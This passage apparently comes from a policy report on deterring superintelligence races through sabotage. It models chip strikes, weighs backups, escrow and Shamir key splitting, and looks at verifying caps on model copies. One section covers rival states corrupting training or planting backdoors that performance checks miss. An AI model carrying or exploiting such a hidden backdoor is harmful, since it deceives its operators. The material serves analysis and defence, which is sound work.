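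A nuclear weapon exploded high in the atmosphere would reach far more. Delaney thinks a few of them could damage power grids and electronics across the United States badly enough to set AI back by years. A backup in Luxembourg would survive, but the Americans would have almost no working hardware at home to load it onto.

### A model of strikes on chips

One quantitative model estimates how long attacks on chips would delay the United States or China in building superintelligence. Its inputs are a target for the largest training run needed, a forecast of global growth in computing power, estimates of each country's share, and a model of how computing power speeds up the discovery of better methods. The target is measured in effective operations, which count improvements in method as if they were extra computing. China's share of the world's computing power starts at about 14% and falls to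 9% by the date of the attack. The model then removes chips from the forecast and calculates how much later each country reaches the target.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50–90% of the country's existing AI computing power | Very little delay, because new chips soon make up the loss |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | Almost ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
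| Medium | Both | A similar peak, with less loss of effect when the attack comes late |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delays |

Even the heaviest strikes in the last year before superintelligence could not delay a country by more than three years. The author's rule of thumb is that strikes in general cause a delay of one to five years.

The victim can shorten the delay by pooling its chips. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving computing power, and of everything built later, to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked, because it receives most of its competitors' chips.

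These results assume that the victim is determined to continue and can pay for it. The author concedes that private investors would be reluctant to build new data centers in a country under bombardment, so the government would have to take over. The attacker, by a conservative count, would have to strike several dozen sites, each of which may need several hits, and the author considers a successful Chinese strike on the United States almost infeasible.

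The model covers destroyed chips but not lost weights, so it cannot show how much longer recovery would take if the attacker also eliminated every copy of the victim's best AI model. The usefulness of a cap on backups depends on that added delay. The retraining formula gives a rough estimate. If the victim could pool 50,000 chips after the strikes, losing a model trained with 10^26 operations would add about two months to a delay that might already last years. If only 5,000 chips were left, the loss could add as much as 19 months, though new chips arriving in the meantime would shorten that.

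Near the end of the race, when AI models do much of the research, a developer that lost its best model would also lose its best researchers, and its methods would improve more slowly until it had trained a replacement. The strike model includes the chips that run these AI researchers but not the loss of the researchers, and nobody seems to have estimated the effect of that loss. It could be the strongest argument that copies matter, because it would delay the stage of development that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

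Several critics of MAIM agree that sabotage can delay an AI project but not stop it for good. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and hardware do not depend on large clusters in particular places, and that big data centers will therefore eventually be unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier. The strike model's author is less confident that methods would improve without chips, because researchers need chips for experiments, but comes to a similar conclusion. MIRI's essay cites what it describes as a limited sample of war games its author has seen, in which the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects and both keep making progress, but more slowly.

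A delay can still be useful because it could give the attacker time to catch up or both governments time to negotiate. If the two sides were only months apart, a two-month delay would be a meaningful share of the lead. But limiting a rival's backups would not permanently halt its project.

### Corrupted training

An attacker who cannot destroy a model might try to corrupt it during training. MIRI's essay argues that developers would probably notice the interference well before training ended, because they follow the model's performance closely. They could then start again or return to the last version they trusted, losing only some progress. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think training results are erratic enough to hide sabotage.

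Both may be right, but about different kinds of tampering. If an attacker makes the model worse at predicting text, the developer's measurements will eventually show it. Those measurements may never detect a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

Going back to an earlier version works only if the developer still has one from before the tampering. For example, an attack on a 60-day training run might begin on day 20 and go unnoticed until day 50. If the developer keeps only the last two weeks of checkpoints, the oldest dates from day 36, so all of them are corrupt and the developer has to start over, losing 50 days. If it had saved a checkpoint every week and deleted none, it could return to day 14 and would lose 36 days.

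Old checkpoints take up little storage. Nine full weekly checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would fit on five of the 40-terabyte cartridges described earlier. A checkpoint's age matters far more than the number of copies, since ten copies of the checkpoint from day 36 would be no better than one.

The developer must also work out when the tampering began, which may be harder than discovering it. Developers usually check a stored file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. With a hash, the developer can confirm that a checkpoint hasn't changed since it was saved on day 36, but not whether training had already gone wrong by then. A cautious developer might therefore return to an earlier checkpoint than necessary and lose good work.

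Even a clean checkpoint is not enough if the cause of the damage remains. If the attacker poisoned the training data, resuming from day 14 with the same data would reintroduce the fault. The developer would also need clean data and code, and would have to be sure the intruder was gone.

If nobody notices the fault until after training, the backups may be useless, because every copy of the finished model contains it, including the tape in the vault. The developer can then retrain from a much older checkpoint or from scratch, and the retraining table gives the likely cost.

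Delaney suggests that China could plant a backdoor in an American model or merely claim that it had. If the American government could not rule out a backdoor, it might not trust the model with military work, which is where a decisive advantage would come from. Additional copies would not settle the doubt. An old copy from before the supposed break-in might, but it would be a weaker model.

A state that expected its rival to have plenty of backups might therefore turn to slow corruption instead of escalating to missiles. That would be better for avoiding war, but it would also be dangerous, because the victim might unknowingly use a sabotaged model.

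A cap on the number of stored copies would hurt the victim most in this situation. An owner allowed only two backups would be tempted to keep the two most recent, which are the most likely to be corrupt. It could keep one recent copy and one old one, but it would have to guess in advance how old the second copy must be to predate the corruption.

### Open-weight models

A developer that lost every copy of its best model could download a slightly worse one the same day. Many companies publish the weights of their models, and no attack or treaty could now remove every copy of those weights.

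The best of these open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. Since January 2026 the gap has averaged four months on Epoch AI's general index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In hacking and other cyber skills, which matter more to a military, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

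The true gap between open and closed models is probably wider. One comparison that included private tests, whose questions developers cannot easily prepare for, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. All these figures also compare open models only with closed models that the public can use. According to 机器之心, the charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), include three unreleased Anthropic models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model available to Anthropic's customers.

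For models already on the market, open weights limit what destroying every copy can achieve. A developer with 5,000 chips would need 19 months to retrain a 10^26-operation model, but it could use an open one instead and be perhaps four to eight months behind where it was. It could also apply its own methods to the open model, which would take far less computing than training from scratch. With 50,000 chips, the open model would matter less, because the developer could recreate its own in two months.

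Open-weight models reduce the value of a backup. In most cases, a tape of a released model saves its owner only a few months of progress. Open models also weaken the objection that a cap on backups would put at risk the models that hospitals and businesses depend on. Many of these users could switch to an open model, with some disruption and loss of quality.

A rival might be satisfied with this outcome. The victim can still use an open-weight model, but the rival can download the same one, so the victim has lost its lead.

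Open models may also be unwelcome to the state that needs them. The strongest ones in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies. If China sabotaged an American agency's model, the agency would have to decide whether to replace it with a Chinese one, whose weights it could not easily check for backdoors. A Chinese developer that lost its own model would have less reason to worry about using one of these.

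None of this helps much with unreleased models. If a developer's best internal model is a year ahead of anything public, destroying every copy could set it back by most of that year, unless it has enough chips to retrain quickly. A cap on backups would therefore matter most for a project that has a secret model far ahead of the public ones but few chips left. Projects would rarely be in that position before an attack, because getting so far ahead takes a great many chips. To put one there, an attacker would have to destroy its data centers as well as the weights.

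## Whether escrow and split keys can satisfy all sides

Each whole copy of a model is another target for thieves. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to reduce this risk by dividing a secret among several holders, so that a few of them together can rebuild it but one alone has nothing useful. An owner could store a backup this way with much less risk of theft.

The developer could also give some of the pieces to outsiders. This would be a form of escrow, in which a third party keeps something valuable and releases it only on agreed conditions. If restoring a model required an outsider's consent, a developer might recover from a fire but not from an attack meant to stop its bid for dominance. The mathematics behind this is sound, but it applies only to the copy the owner chooses to divide.

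### Shamir's threshold scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for every group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses school algebra instead of locks.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of five holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The line crosses the vertical axis at 7, the secret, and each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line.

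| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 |

If holders 1 and 3 meet, they can see the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4. Going back one step from 11 gives 7. Any other pair would get the same answer, because two points determine a line.

Holder 1, acting alone, knows only one point, and many lines pass through it. In ordinary arithmetic, the holder could still learn something about the secret. If the holder knew that the slope was never negative, for example, the secret could not be more than 11. Shamir avoids this by using clock arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero on reaching a chosen prime. With a prime of 31, the five shares stay the same, but the secret could now be any number from 0 to 30, and exactly one slope fits each. Since the owner chose the slope at random, all 31 secrets are equally likely, and no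 computer could narrow them down.

To require three holders instead of two, the owner uses the curve y = secret + ax + bx², where a and b are random numbers. Determining this curve takes three points. In general, a k-of-n threshold scheme uses k − 1 random numbers. Any k of the n shares rebuild the secret, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

### Splitting the file or splitting the key

A weight file is a long string of numbers, so an owner could cut it into blocks and apply Shamir's method to each block. Each share would be as large as the file, so five shares of a 2-terabyte model would take up 10 terabytes.

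The more common approach is to encrypt the file and split only the key. A strong key for AES, the standard cipher for stored data, is 32 bytes long, and so is each share of it. The owner can then keep the encrypted file and one share of the key at each site.

In 1993 Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, found a way to shrink the file as well. For a 3-of-5 scheme, it works as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the file with a random key.
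2. An erasure code turns the encrypted file into five fragments, any three of which are enough to restore it. Each fragment is a third of the file's size.
3. The owner splits the key into five shares by Shamir's method.
4. Each holder receives one fragment and one share of the key.

The erasure code also uses points on a curve, but all the numbers in the curve's formula come from the file, with no random ones to hide it. This keeps the fragments short, and their secrecy depends on the encryption.

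| Method, for a 2 TB model and a 3-of-5 scheme | Each site stores | All five sites store | Secrecy depends on a cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares of the whole file | 2 TB | 10 TB | No |
| Encrypted file at every site, key split | 2 TB and a 32-byte share | 10 TB | Yes |
| Krawczyk's method | 0.67 TB and a 32-byte share | 3.3 TB | Yes |

Krawczyk had in mind databases shared among servers, where the saving in storage and network traffic is large. The saving matters little for a backup on tape. Cryptographers have usually treated shares as large as the original file as wasteful, but an owner of frontier weights can easily afford the extra storage.

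### Theft and survival with divided backups

The example used earlier for whole copies gave each site a 2% chance of theft in a year and a 30% chance of destruction in an attack, both invented figures. The same figures show what dividing the backup achieves. If *p* is the chance of theft at a site, *q* the chance of destruction, and the sites are independent:

- Chance that thieves get the model = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)
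- Chance that the backup survives = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × (1 − *q*)^*i* × *q*^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sites out of *n*. For a 2-of-5 scheme, it is quicker to subtract the cases in which thieves rob no site or just one, and those in which no site or just one survives:

- Theft: 1 − 0.98^5 − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4 = 1 − 0.90392 − 0.09224 = 0.00384, or about 0.4%
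- Survival: 1 − 0.3^5 − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 = 1 − 0.00243 − 0.02835 = 0.96922, or 96.9%

For a 3-of-5 scheme:

- Theft: 10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 + 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 + 0.02^5 = 0.00008, or about 0.008%
- Survival: 10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.30870 + 0.36015 + 0.16807 = 0.83692, or 83.7%

The last two columns of the table assume the same shared dangers as before, which account for 1.5 percentage points of the theft risk and 10 points of the loss risk.

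| Backup | Theft in a year, independent | Survival of an attack, independent | Theft in a year, partly shared | Survival of an attack, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole copies | 5.9% | 97.3% | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Five whole copies | 9.6% | 99.8% | 4.0% | 90.0% |
| 2-of-5 shares | 0.4% | 96.9% | 1.5% | 89.1% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 0.008% | 83.7% | 1.5% | 83.1% |

If the sites are independent, a 2-of-5 backup survives about as often as three whole copies, with a fifteenth of the theft risk. Moving to 3-of-5 lowers the chance of survival by 13 percentage points to reduce a theft risk that was already small. An owner with enough sites can avoid that loss with a 3-of-7 scheme, which survives 97.1% of the time and gives thieves about a 0.03% chance of success.

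Shared weaknesses remove much of this benefit, because a thief who bribes an administrator with access to every site gets all the shares, whatever the threshold. The theft risk in the table then stays at about 1.5% for both schemes, which is lower than the 4% for five whole copies but far above 0.008%.

Thieves can also keep a stolen share, which is useless alone, and steal another years later. Over ten years, each site in the example has an 18% chance of theft, which gives thieves a 23% chance of collecting two shares out of five. Shamir suggested regularly issuing new shares from a new line through the same secret, because an old share and a new one can't be combined to recover it. If the owner replaces the shares every year and destroys the old ones, the ten-year risk falls to about 4%.

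### How many sites a rival must destroy

A rival can make a divided backup unrecoverable by destroying *n* − *k* + 1 of its *n* shares, because fewer than *k* then remain and nobody can rebuild the secret. That means destroying four sites in a 2-of-5 scheme and three in a 3-of-5 scheme.

Two governments could write that number into an agreement. It would give them finer control than a cap on whole copies, because accidents and attacks affect a threshold scheme very differently. The next table is based on an assumed 1% chance of an accident at each site and an assumed 90% chance that a determined rival who knows where the sites are could destroy any one of them. The theft risk is still 2% per site.

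| Backup | Chance that accidents destroy it | Chance that an attack destroys it | Theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole copies | 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 4.0% |
| Five whole copies | 1 in 10 billion | 59% | 9.6% |
| 2-of-5 shares | 1 in 20 million | 92% | 0.4% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.008% |

In the example, the 3-of-5 scheme is better for everyone than a cap of two whole backups. Accidents are a tenth as likely to destroy the backup, since it survives fires at one or two sites, and theft is far less likely. A rival that attacks all five sites can still almost always destroy the backup by leaving too few shares to rebuild it.

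Dividing the backup also eases the conflict over secrecy. If an owner tells a rival where its whole copies are, a thief who learns the locations needs to rob only one site. With 3-of-5 shares, the thief would have to rob three. The owner could therefore declare its sites at much lower risk.

However, a missile may not destroy every copy of a key share, because a share is only 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. A custodian who keeps a spare slip at home has in effect added an undeclared site. If the weight file itself is split, its shares are harder to copy unnoticed, though each still fits on one tape. These larger shares would be preferable for an agreement meant to keep backups vulnerable.

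### Shares held by a neutral body or a rival

Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. He also pointed out that a more important member can hold more than one share. If three shares are needed to restore a model, its owner might hold two, and a neutral body and the rival state one each. The owner could then restore the model with the help of either outsider. The two outsiders could not restore it without the owner, but they could block the owner if both refused to help.

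Raising the threshold to four would give each outsider a veto. A rival would presumably refuse to restore a project it had just sabotaged, which is what a supporter of MAIM would want. But it might also refuse after an accidental fire, to gain a few months or extract a concession. Shamir warned that vetoes can paralyze a group. A developer would have to be very confident that its own buildings could protect the weights before accepting a veto, and it would then have little need for the backup.

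A neutral body has less reason to abuse its share of the key, but it would have to decide when to release that share. If the rule were "after accidents but not after sabotage", the body would need to determine the cause of a fire or a corrupted file, possibly within days, and covert sabotage is designed to look like an accident. Both governments would put pressure on the body, and a wrong decision either way would favor one of them.

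A hostile holder could also hand back a false share. In the example with the number 7, if holder 3 returned 20 instead of 19, holders 1 and 3 would calculate a secret of 22, and they could not tell from the answer or the method that it was wrong. With a file of weights, the result would be gibberish. Krawczyk describes a version that detects altered shares using digital signatures or similar fingerprints. It works as long as enough honest holders remain to reach the threshold, so two dishonest holders could not prevent recovery in a 3-of-5 scheme.

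A veto share is somewhat like the "joint off-switches" that Hendrycks and colleagues list among the ways to make MAIM more stable. They call these multilateral maiming, in contrast to one state's sabotage of another, but they don't explain in their chapter on deterrence how such a switch would work. For an encrypted backup, one method would be cryptographic erasure, which makes data unreadable by destroying the key. If the key is split into five shares, with three needed to reconstruct it, any three holders can erase the backup by each deleting their 32-byte share. This requires no physical attack on a vault, and the three holders can be in different countries.

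Erasure would also help with Olle Häggström's worry about a released model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that had encrypted all its backups could make them unreadable by destroying enough shares of the key, provided that nobody had kept a spare. It would not need to track down every tape.

Escrow and split keys would not switch off a running model, because deleting a backup key does not affect the weights already loaded on its chips. A joint off-switch would have to act on the chips themselves, for instance by making them stop unless both governments regularly renewed a signed permission. This would be much harder to engineer than a split key, and the owner would physically possess the hardware.

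### The owner's other copies

The main objection to the whole approach is that the owner still has the working copies from which it made the divided backup, and it can make another backup from them in an hour or two. If the owner generated the encryption key itself, it could also have written the key down before dividing it. Dividing a backup therefore protects against theft, but it doesn't stop an owner that wants to withstand sabotage from keeping a complete copy.

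Defenders of escrow could offer three safeguards. Sealed hardware could generate the key and never release it. Witnesses could watch the owner divide the backup and destroy the old shares. Inspectors could monitor the live system for signs of further copying.

Sealed hardware can establish that no person ever saw the 32-byte key, but the unencrypted weights would still be on the training machines, where someone could save a copy. To prevent this, the weights would have to stay inside sealed hardware from the start of training, and that hardware would have to withstand tampering by its own owner, who can take as long as needed to dismantle it. The secure modes that RAND examined in 2024 did not meet these requirements.

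Similarly, witnesses to a ceremony can confirm what happens in the room, but not whether an engineer copied the weights beforehand. The ceremony also covers only one version of the weights, and if training is still under way, a better one will soon exist.

Monitoring is the only safeguard aimed at the extra copy itself, though whether inspectors could find an undeclared copy is a separate question. Its effectiveness depends on whether the file or the key is split. A monitor that limits how much data leaves a building might detect a 2-terabyte file, but it could not detect a 32-byte key. If the encrypted file is openly stored at five sites, a cheating owner needs to smuggle out only the key. If the whole file is instead split into Shamir shares, there is no key, so the owner would have to hide a second copy of the file.

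Even without any of these safeguards, escrow could make an undeclared copy stronger evidence of bad faith than it would be under a cap alone. A developer whose divided backup would survive a fire has far fewer innocent reasons to keep an extra copy.

### The internet's root key

Since 2010, custodians have combined sealed hardware, witnesses and thresholds to guard a key on which much of the internet relies. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Each level's signatures authenticate the level below it, and a single root key authenticates the top level.

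APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the witnesses, describes the sealed devices that hold the root key. The devices can destroy the key automatically if they detect tampering. They never connect to a network, and staff switch them on only under strict procedures. *Key Ceremony Roles*, from IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, sets out who must be present. Two people open two safes, one containing the devices and the other the credentials that activate them. Activation takes three of seven smart cards, which are held by members of the internet community, not employees.

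A separate group can recover certain master material if the ordinary arrangements fail. This takes five of seven recovery shares, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. The higher threshold makes sense for a procedure that people should rarely use. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the holders by name and country. One, from Trinidad and Tobago, has held a share since 2010, and the reserves include people from Morocco, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

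The custodians have also managed to replace the key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's internet domain, records that the root began using a new key on October 11, 2026. The change went as planned, though some systems reportedly had trouble. The old key is due to be revoked in January 2027. The root servers had started publishing the new key in January 2025, 21 months before anyone signed with it, whereas Mistral trained and finished Large 4 in about three months.

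The root key is therefore good evidence that strangers from many countries can share custody of something important for 16 years, but much weaker evidence that rivals could. Everyone involved wants the domain name system to work, and nobody gains from keeping a private copy of the key, because anyone who checked a forged signature against the official records would notice it. A state could secretly run a copy of a model for years.

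The root key is also much easier to protect than model weights. A sealed device can generate the key and do all the signing itself, because signing takes very little computation. A frontier model is trained on thousands of chips and needs at least one server to run. If the custodians lost the root key, they could create another, though with considerable disruption, so they can use hardware that destroys the key at the first sign of tampering. A developer would be reluctant to trust its last surviving backup to such a device.

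### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip shows what can happen when the people subject to escrow don't want it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that makers of secure telephones use an encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications for the United States. Each chip had its own key, split into two halves that together let the government decrypt calls. One half went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, and the other to an office of the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both.

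This was a 2-of-2 scheme, and its weakness was in the telephone. Each call had to begin with a block of data identifying the chip whose key investigators would need to request. The receiving chip checked this block before decrypting anything, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, or less than an hour. The two parties could then use the government's strong cipher with a block that was useless to investigators.

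Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the scheme, customers bought few of the telephones, and anyone who disliked the chip could use other encryption. The government gave the scheme up within about three years for these reasons, not because of Blaze's method. The choice of custodians also hurt the scheme, since both belonged to the executive branch, which wanted access.

A developer under an escrow agreement would be in the telephone user's position, with even more control over the equipment. It could deposit a split backup that passed every check and keep another copy elsewhere. It could also deposit shares of the wrong file, perhaps an older or weaker model, and nobody could detect this without reassembling the file and testing it. That test would assemble the whole model in one place, which splitting it was meant to prevent.

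### Encrypted copies and AI-found weaknesses

Splitting the key protects an encrypted backup only until someone breaks the cipher, and AI models have recently become good at finding flaws in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on mathematical problems that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

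The statement doesn't name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared an NSA warning of December 2 with the agency's earlier advice and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. These curves are used in public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) interprets the warning similarly, and notes that the NSA still accepts RSA, an older public-key method, even though it urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. So advice about which algorithm to trust can change while a file is still in storage.

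None of this opens an encrypted tape directly. An owner would encrypt the weights with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to lock and unlock the data. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Green (2026) explains why such ciphers look harder to break than public-key methods. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle, whereas public-key methods need a tidy mathematical structure that an attacker may learn to exploit. Green wrote this in July, before the December findings.

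The best published result against AES from an AI model supports that view. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company's Mythos Preview model sped up an attack by a factor of 200 to 800 on a weakened version of the cipher, which has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Even so, the attacker would first have to persuade the owner to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. A 2-terabyte backup contains about 2^37 blocks, and the thief chooses none of them.

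The delivery of the shares is more likely to be the weak point. An owner in California who sends a share of a key to a custodian in Geneva would normally protect it with public-key cryptography. An eavesdropper who recorded enough shares in transit could rebuild the key once the public-key method was broken, without having to break AES. Krawczyk makes the general point that an insecure channel to the holders compromises the whole scheme. Sending the shares by courier would avoid the problem, and encrypting them under the post-quantum standards should too.

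Careful custody cannot make up for a weak algorithm either. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (February 2026) would have moved the internet's root key from RSA to P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda thinks are at risk. Safes and smart cards would not have protected the key from someone who could calculate it from public information.

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real test of readiness is how easily an organization can change its algorithms. An owner can re-encrypt the copies it holds with a new algorithm, but not a copy already taken. A custodian or host country could make such a copy without leaving a trace and keep it until it can break the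 encryption.

For most models, stealing an encrypted copy and waiting to break the cipher would hardly be worthwhile. If publicly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, a thief who breaks the cipher in ten years will have an obsolete model. The risk is greater for a model that its developer withheld as too dangerous to release, since instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date. The risk is also greater if the cipher is broken soon. Anthropic says that language models went in one year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

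Cryptographic erasure depends on the cipher in the same way. If one party keeps the encrypted file after the others have destroyed their key shares, it could recover the model if the cipher were later broken. The parties could not easily rule this out, because the developers who own the most valuable weights are also among those best placed to break ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret, for good reasons, so only a small group knows how far they have got.

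Shamir shares of the whole file avoid this danger because they involve no cipher. Two shares from a 3-of-5 scheme are equally consistent with every possible file of that length, so no advance in mathematics will let a thief recover the file from them. The method requires 10 terabytes of tape, which is a small amount for a backup that has to stay secret for decades.

In practice, though, the guarantee is easy to lose. Krawczyk observes that most systems described as perfectly secret depend on a cipher, either because the owner encrypts the shares to send them or because a formula generates the "random" numbers. To avoid both, the owner of a 2-terabyte model would need 4 terabytes of random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and someone to carry each tape to its vault. The owner would have to repeat all this whenever it replaced the shares.

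## Whether a cap on copies could be verified

A cap on backups or an escrow agreement fails if the owner keeps even one secret tape. A rival asked to rely on either would want inspectors to confirm that the declared copies are what the owner says they are, that the owner has destroyed the copies it promised to destroy, and that no undeclared copy exists.

Inspectors can already check declared copies fairly well, and they can watch someone shred a tape. Ruling out undeclared copies is much harder. A copy fits in a coat pocket, and a tape on a shelf draws no power and gives off no heat or radiation. Copies are also identical to the original, so an inspector can't tell from one file whether others exist.

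No tool does all three jobs, and each rests on assumptions that a determined owner could try to break.

| Tool | What inspectors can learn | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory with hashes | The file in front of them is the declared one | The owner declared the right file |
| Watermark in each copy | Which copy a leaked file came from | The leaked file turns up with its mark intact |
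| Seals and cameras | Nobody has opened a container since the last visit | Nobody can forge the seal |
| Proof of secure erasure | One device has overwritten its whole memory | They know the size of its memory, and it gets no outside help |
| Outbound limit | No whole copy has left over the network since monitoring began | The limit covers every line, and nobody carries a copy out |
| Inspections | What is in the places they visit | They visit the right places |
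| Spies and whistleblowers | Sometimes, that a hidden copy exists | Someone who knows about it talks |

### Checking the declared copies

The owner would first give its rival a list of backups with the location, date and hash of each. Inspectors would choose a site, put a backup tape from it in a drive and calculate the hash themselves. If the owner has encrypted the backup, the inspectors can hash the encrypted file without learning anything about the model. Both sides would have to trust the drive, though. The owner's drive might display the expected hash whatever was on the tape, and the inspectors' drive might keep a copy of the data it read.

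A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the owner declared it, but the owner could have declared a mediocre model instead of its best one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to tie a file to a particular model. While the model runs, a protected area of the chip calculates the hash of the weights in use, and inspectors compare it with the hash of the trained model. Inspectors could also repeat parts of the training run and check that they get the same weights. Scher and Thiergart expected the chip method to take one to four years to develop and were unsure whether existing chips would be secure enough.

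Hashes can't help inspectors count copies, because every exact copy has the same one. Watermarks could make each copy distinct. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to protect weights against thieves and preferred forensic watermarks, which it found effective and cheap. The owner slightly changes the weights in each copy, and the pattern of changes identifies that copy. If a stolen model turns up, the owner can tell which site it came from.

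Under a cap, the marks would also work as serial numbers. An inspector who found a tape with an unlisted mark would know that it was undeclared, and two tapes with the same mark would show that someone had duplicated one of them. But the owner still has the unmarked original, and inspectors can't read the mark on a tape they never find. Watermarks are therefore much more useful to an owner guarding against theft than to a rival checking whether the owner has kept to the cap.

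Seals are simpler and have been used for longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts them on containers of nuclear material so that inspectors can see whether anyone has opened one between visits. Seals would suit a cap that allowed only old backups, because a tape that inspectors sealed in January can't contain a model that finished training in June. A seal would also reveal if anyone had taken the tape out to copy it, but not if someone had copied it before the inspectors arrived.

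### Confirming that a copy was destroyed

Inspectors can check a tape's hash and then watch the owner burn or shred the cartridge. Verification is harder for servers because the owner will want to keep using them. The owner needs a way to show that a server no longer contains the weights without destroying it.

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a method in 2010 for sensors and other cheap devices. In its simplest form it has four steps:

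1. The inspector's computer sends the device random data, exactly as much as the device's memory can hold.
2. The device writes the random data over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends all the data back.
4. The inspector's computer checks that it matches.

Nobody can compress random data, so a device with no spare memory can return it only by overwriting its old contents. If the device kept even 32 bytes of those contents, it would have to guess 256 random bits, with a 1 in 2^256 chance of success. Perito and Tsudik also give a faster version in which the device returns only a short code calculated from the data. The last part of the data to arrive is the key for that calculation, so the device can't start calculating early and discard data as it arrives.

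The proof works only if the inspector knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device gets no help from another machine during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a factory sensor that may have a virus, but poor for a data center whose owner is the suspect, since the owner can add a drive that the inspectors don't know about. Perito and Tsudik say that software checks cannot, in general, succeed against someone who modifies the hardware.

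Help from another machine is almost as serious a problem. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that earlier protocols are "trivially defeated" if a device can pass the work to an accomplice. Their own protocols allow for an accomplice as long as its connection to the device is slow, because the inspector times the device's answers. But the machines in an AI data center have some of the fastest connections in existence, so inspectors would have to disconnect each machine before testing it, or test all of them at once.

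Scale is a further obstacle. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small processors with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were practical, though they could take several seconds on slow devices. A terabyte is more than two million times as large as the biggest of those memories, and sending enough random data to fill a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a 10-gigabit line would take about nine days. The paper also distinguishes this kind of erasure, which is meant to remove malicious software, from the permanent destruction that a cap would need, which would have to defeat a forensic laboratory.

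Even a perfect proof would cover only one machine, not copies made from it earlier. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem", partly because ordinary training makes so many copies. Tamper-proof training logs would not be enough, because someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider.

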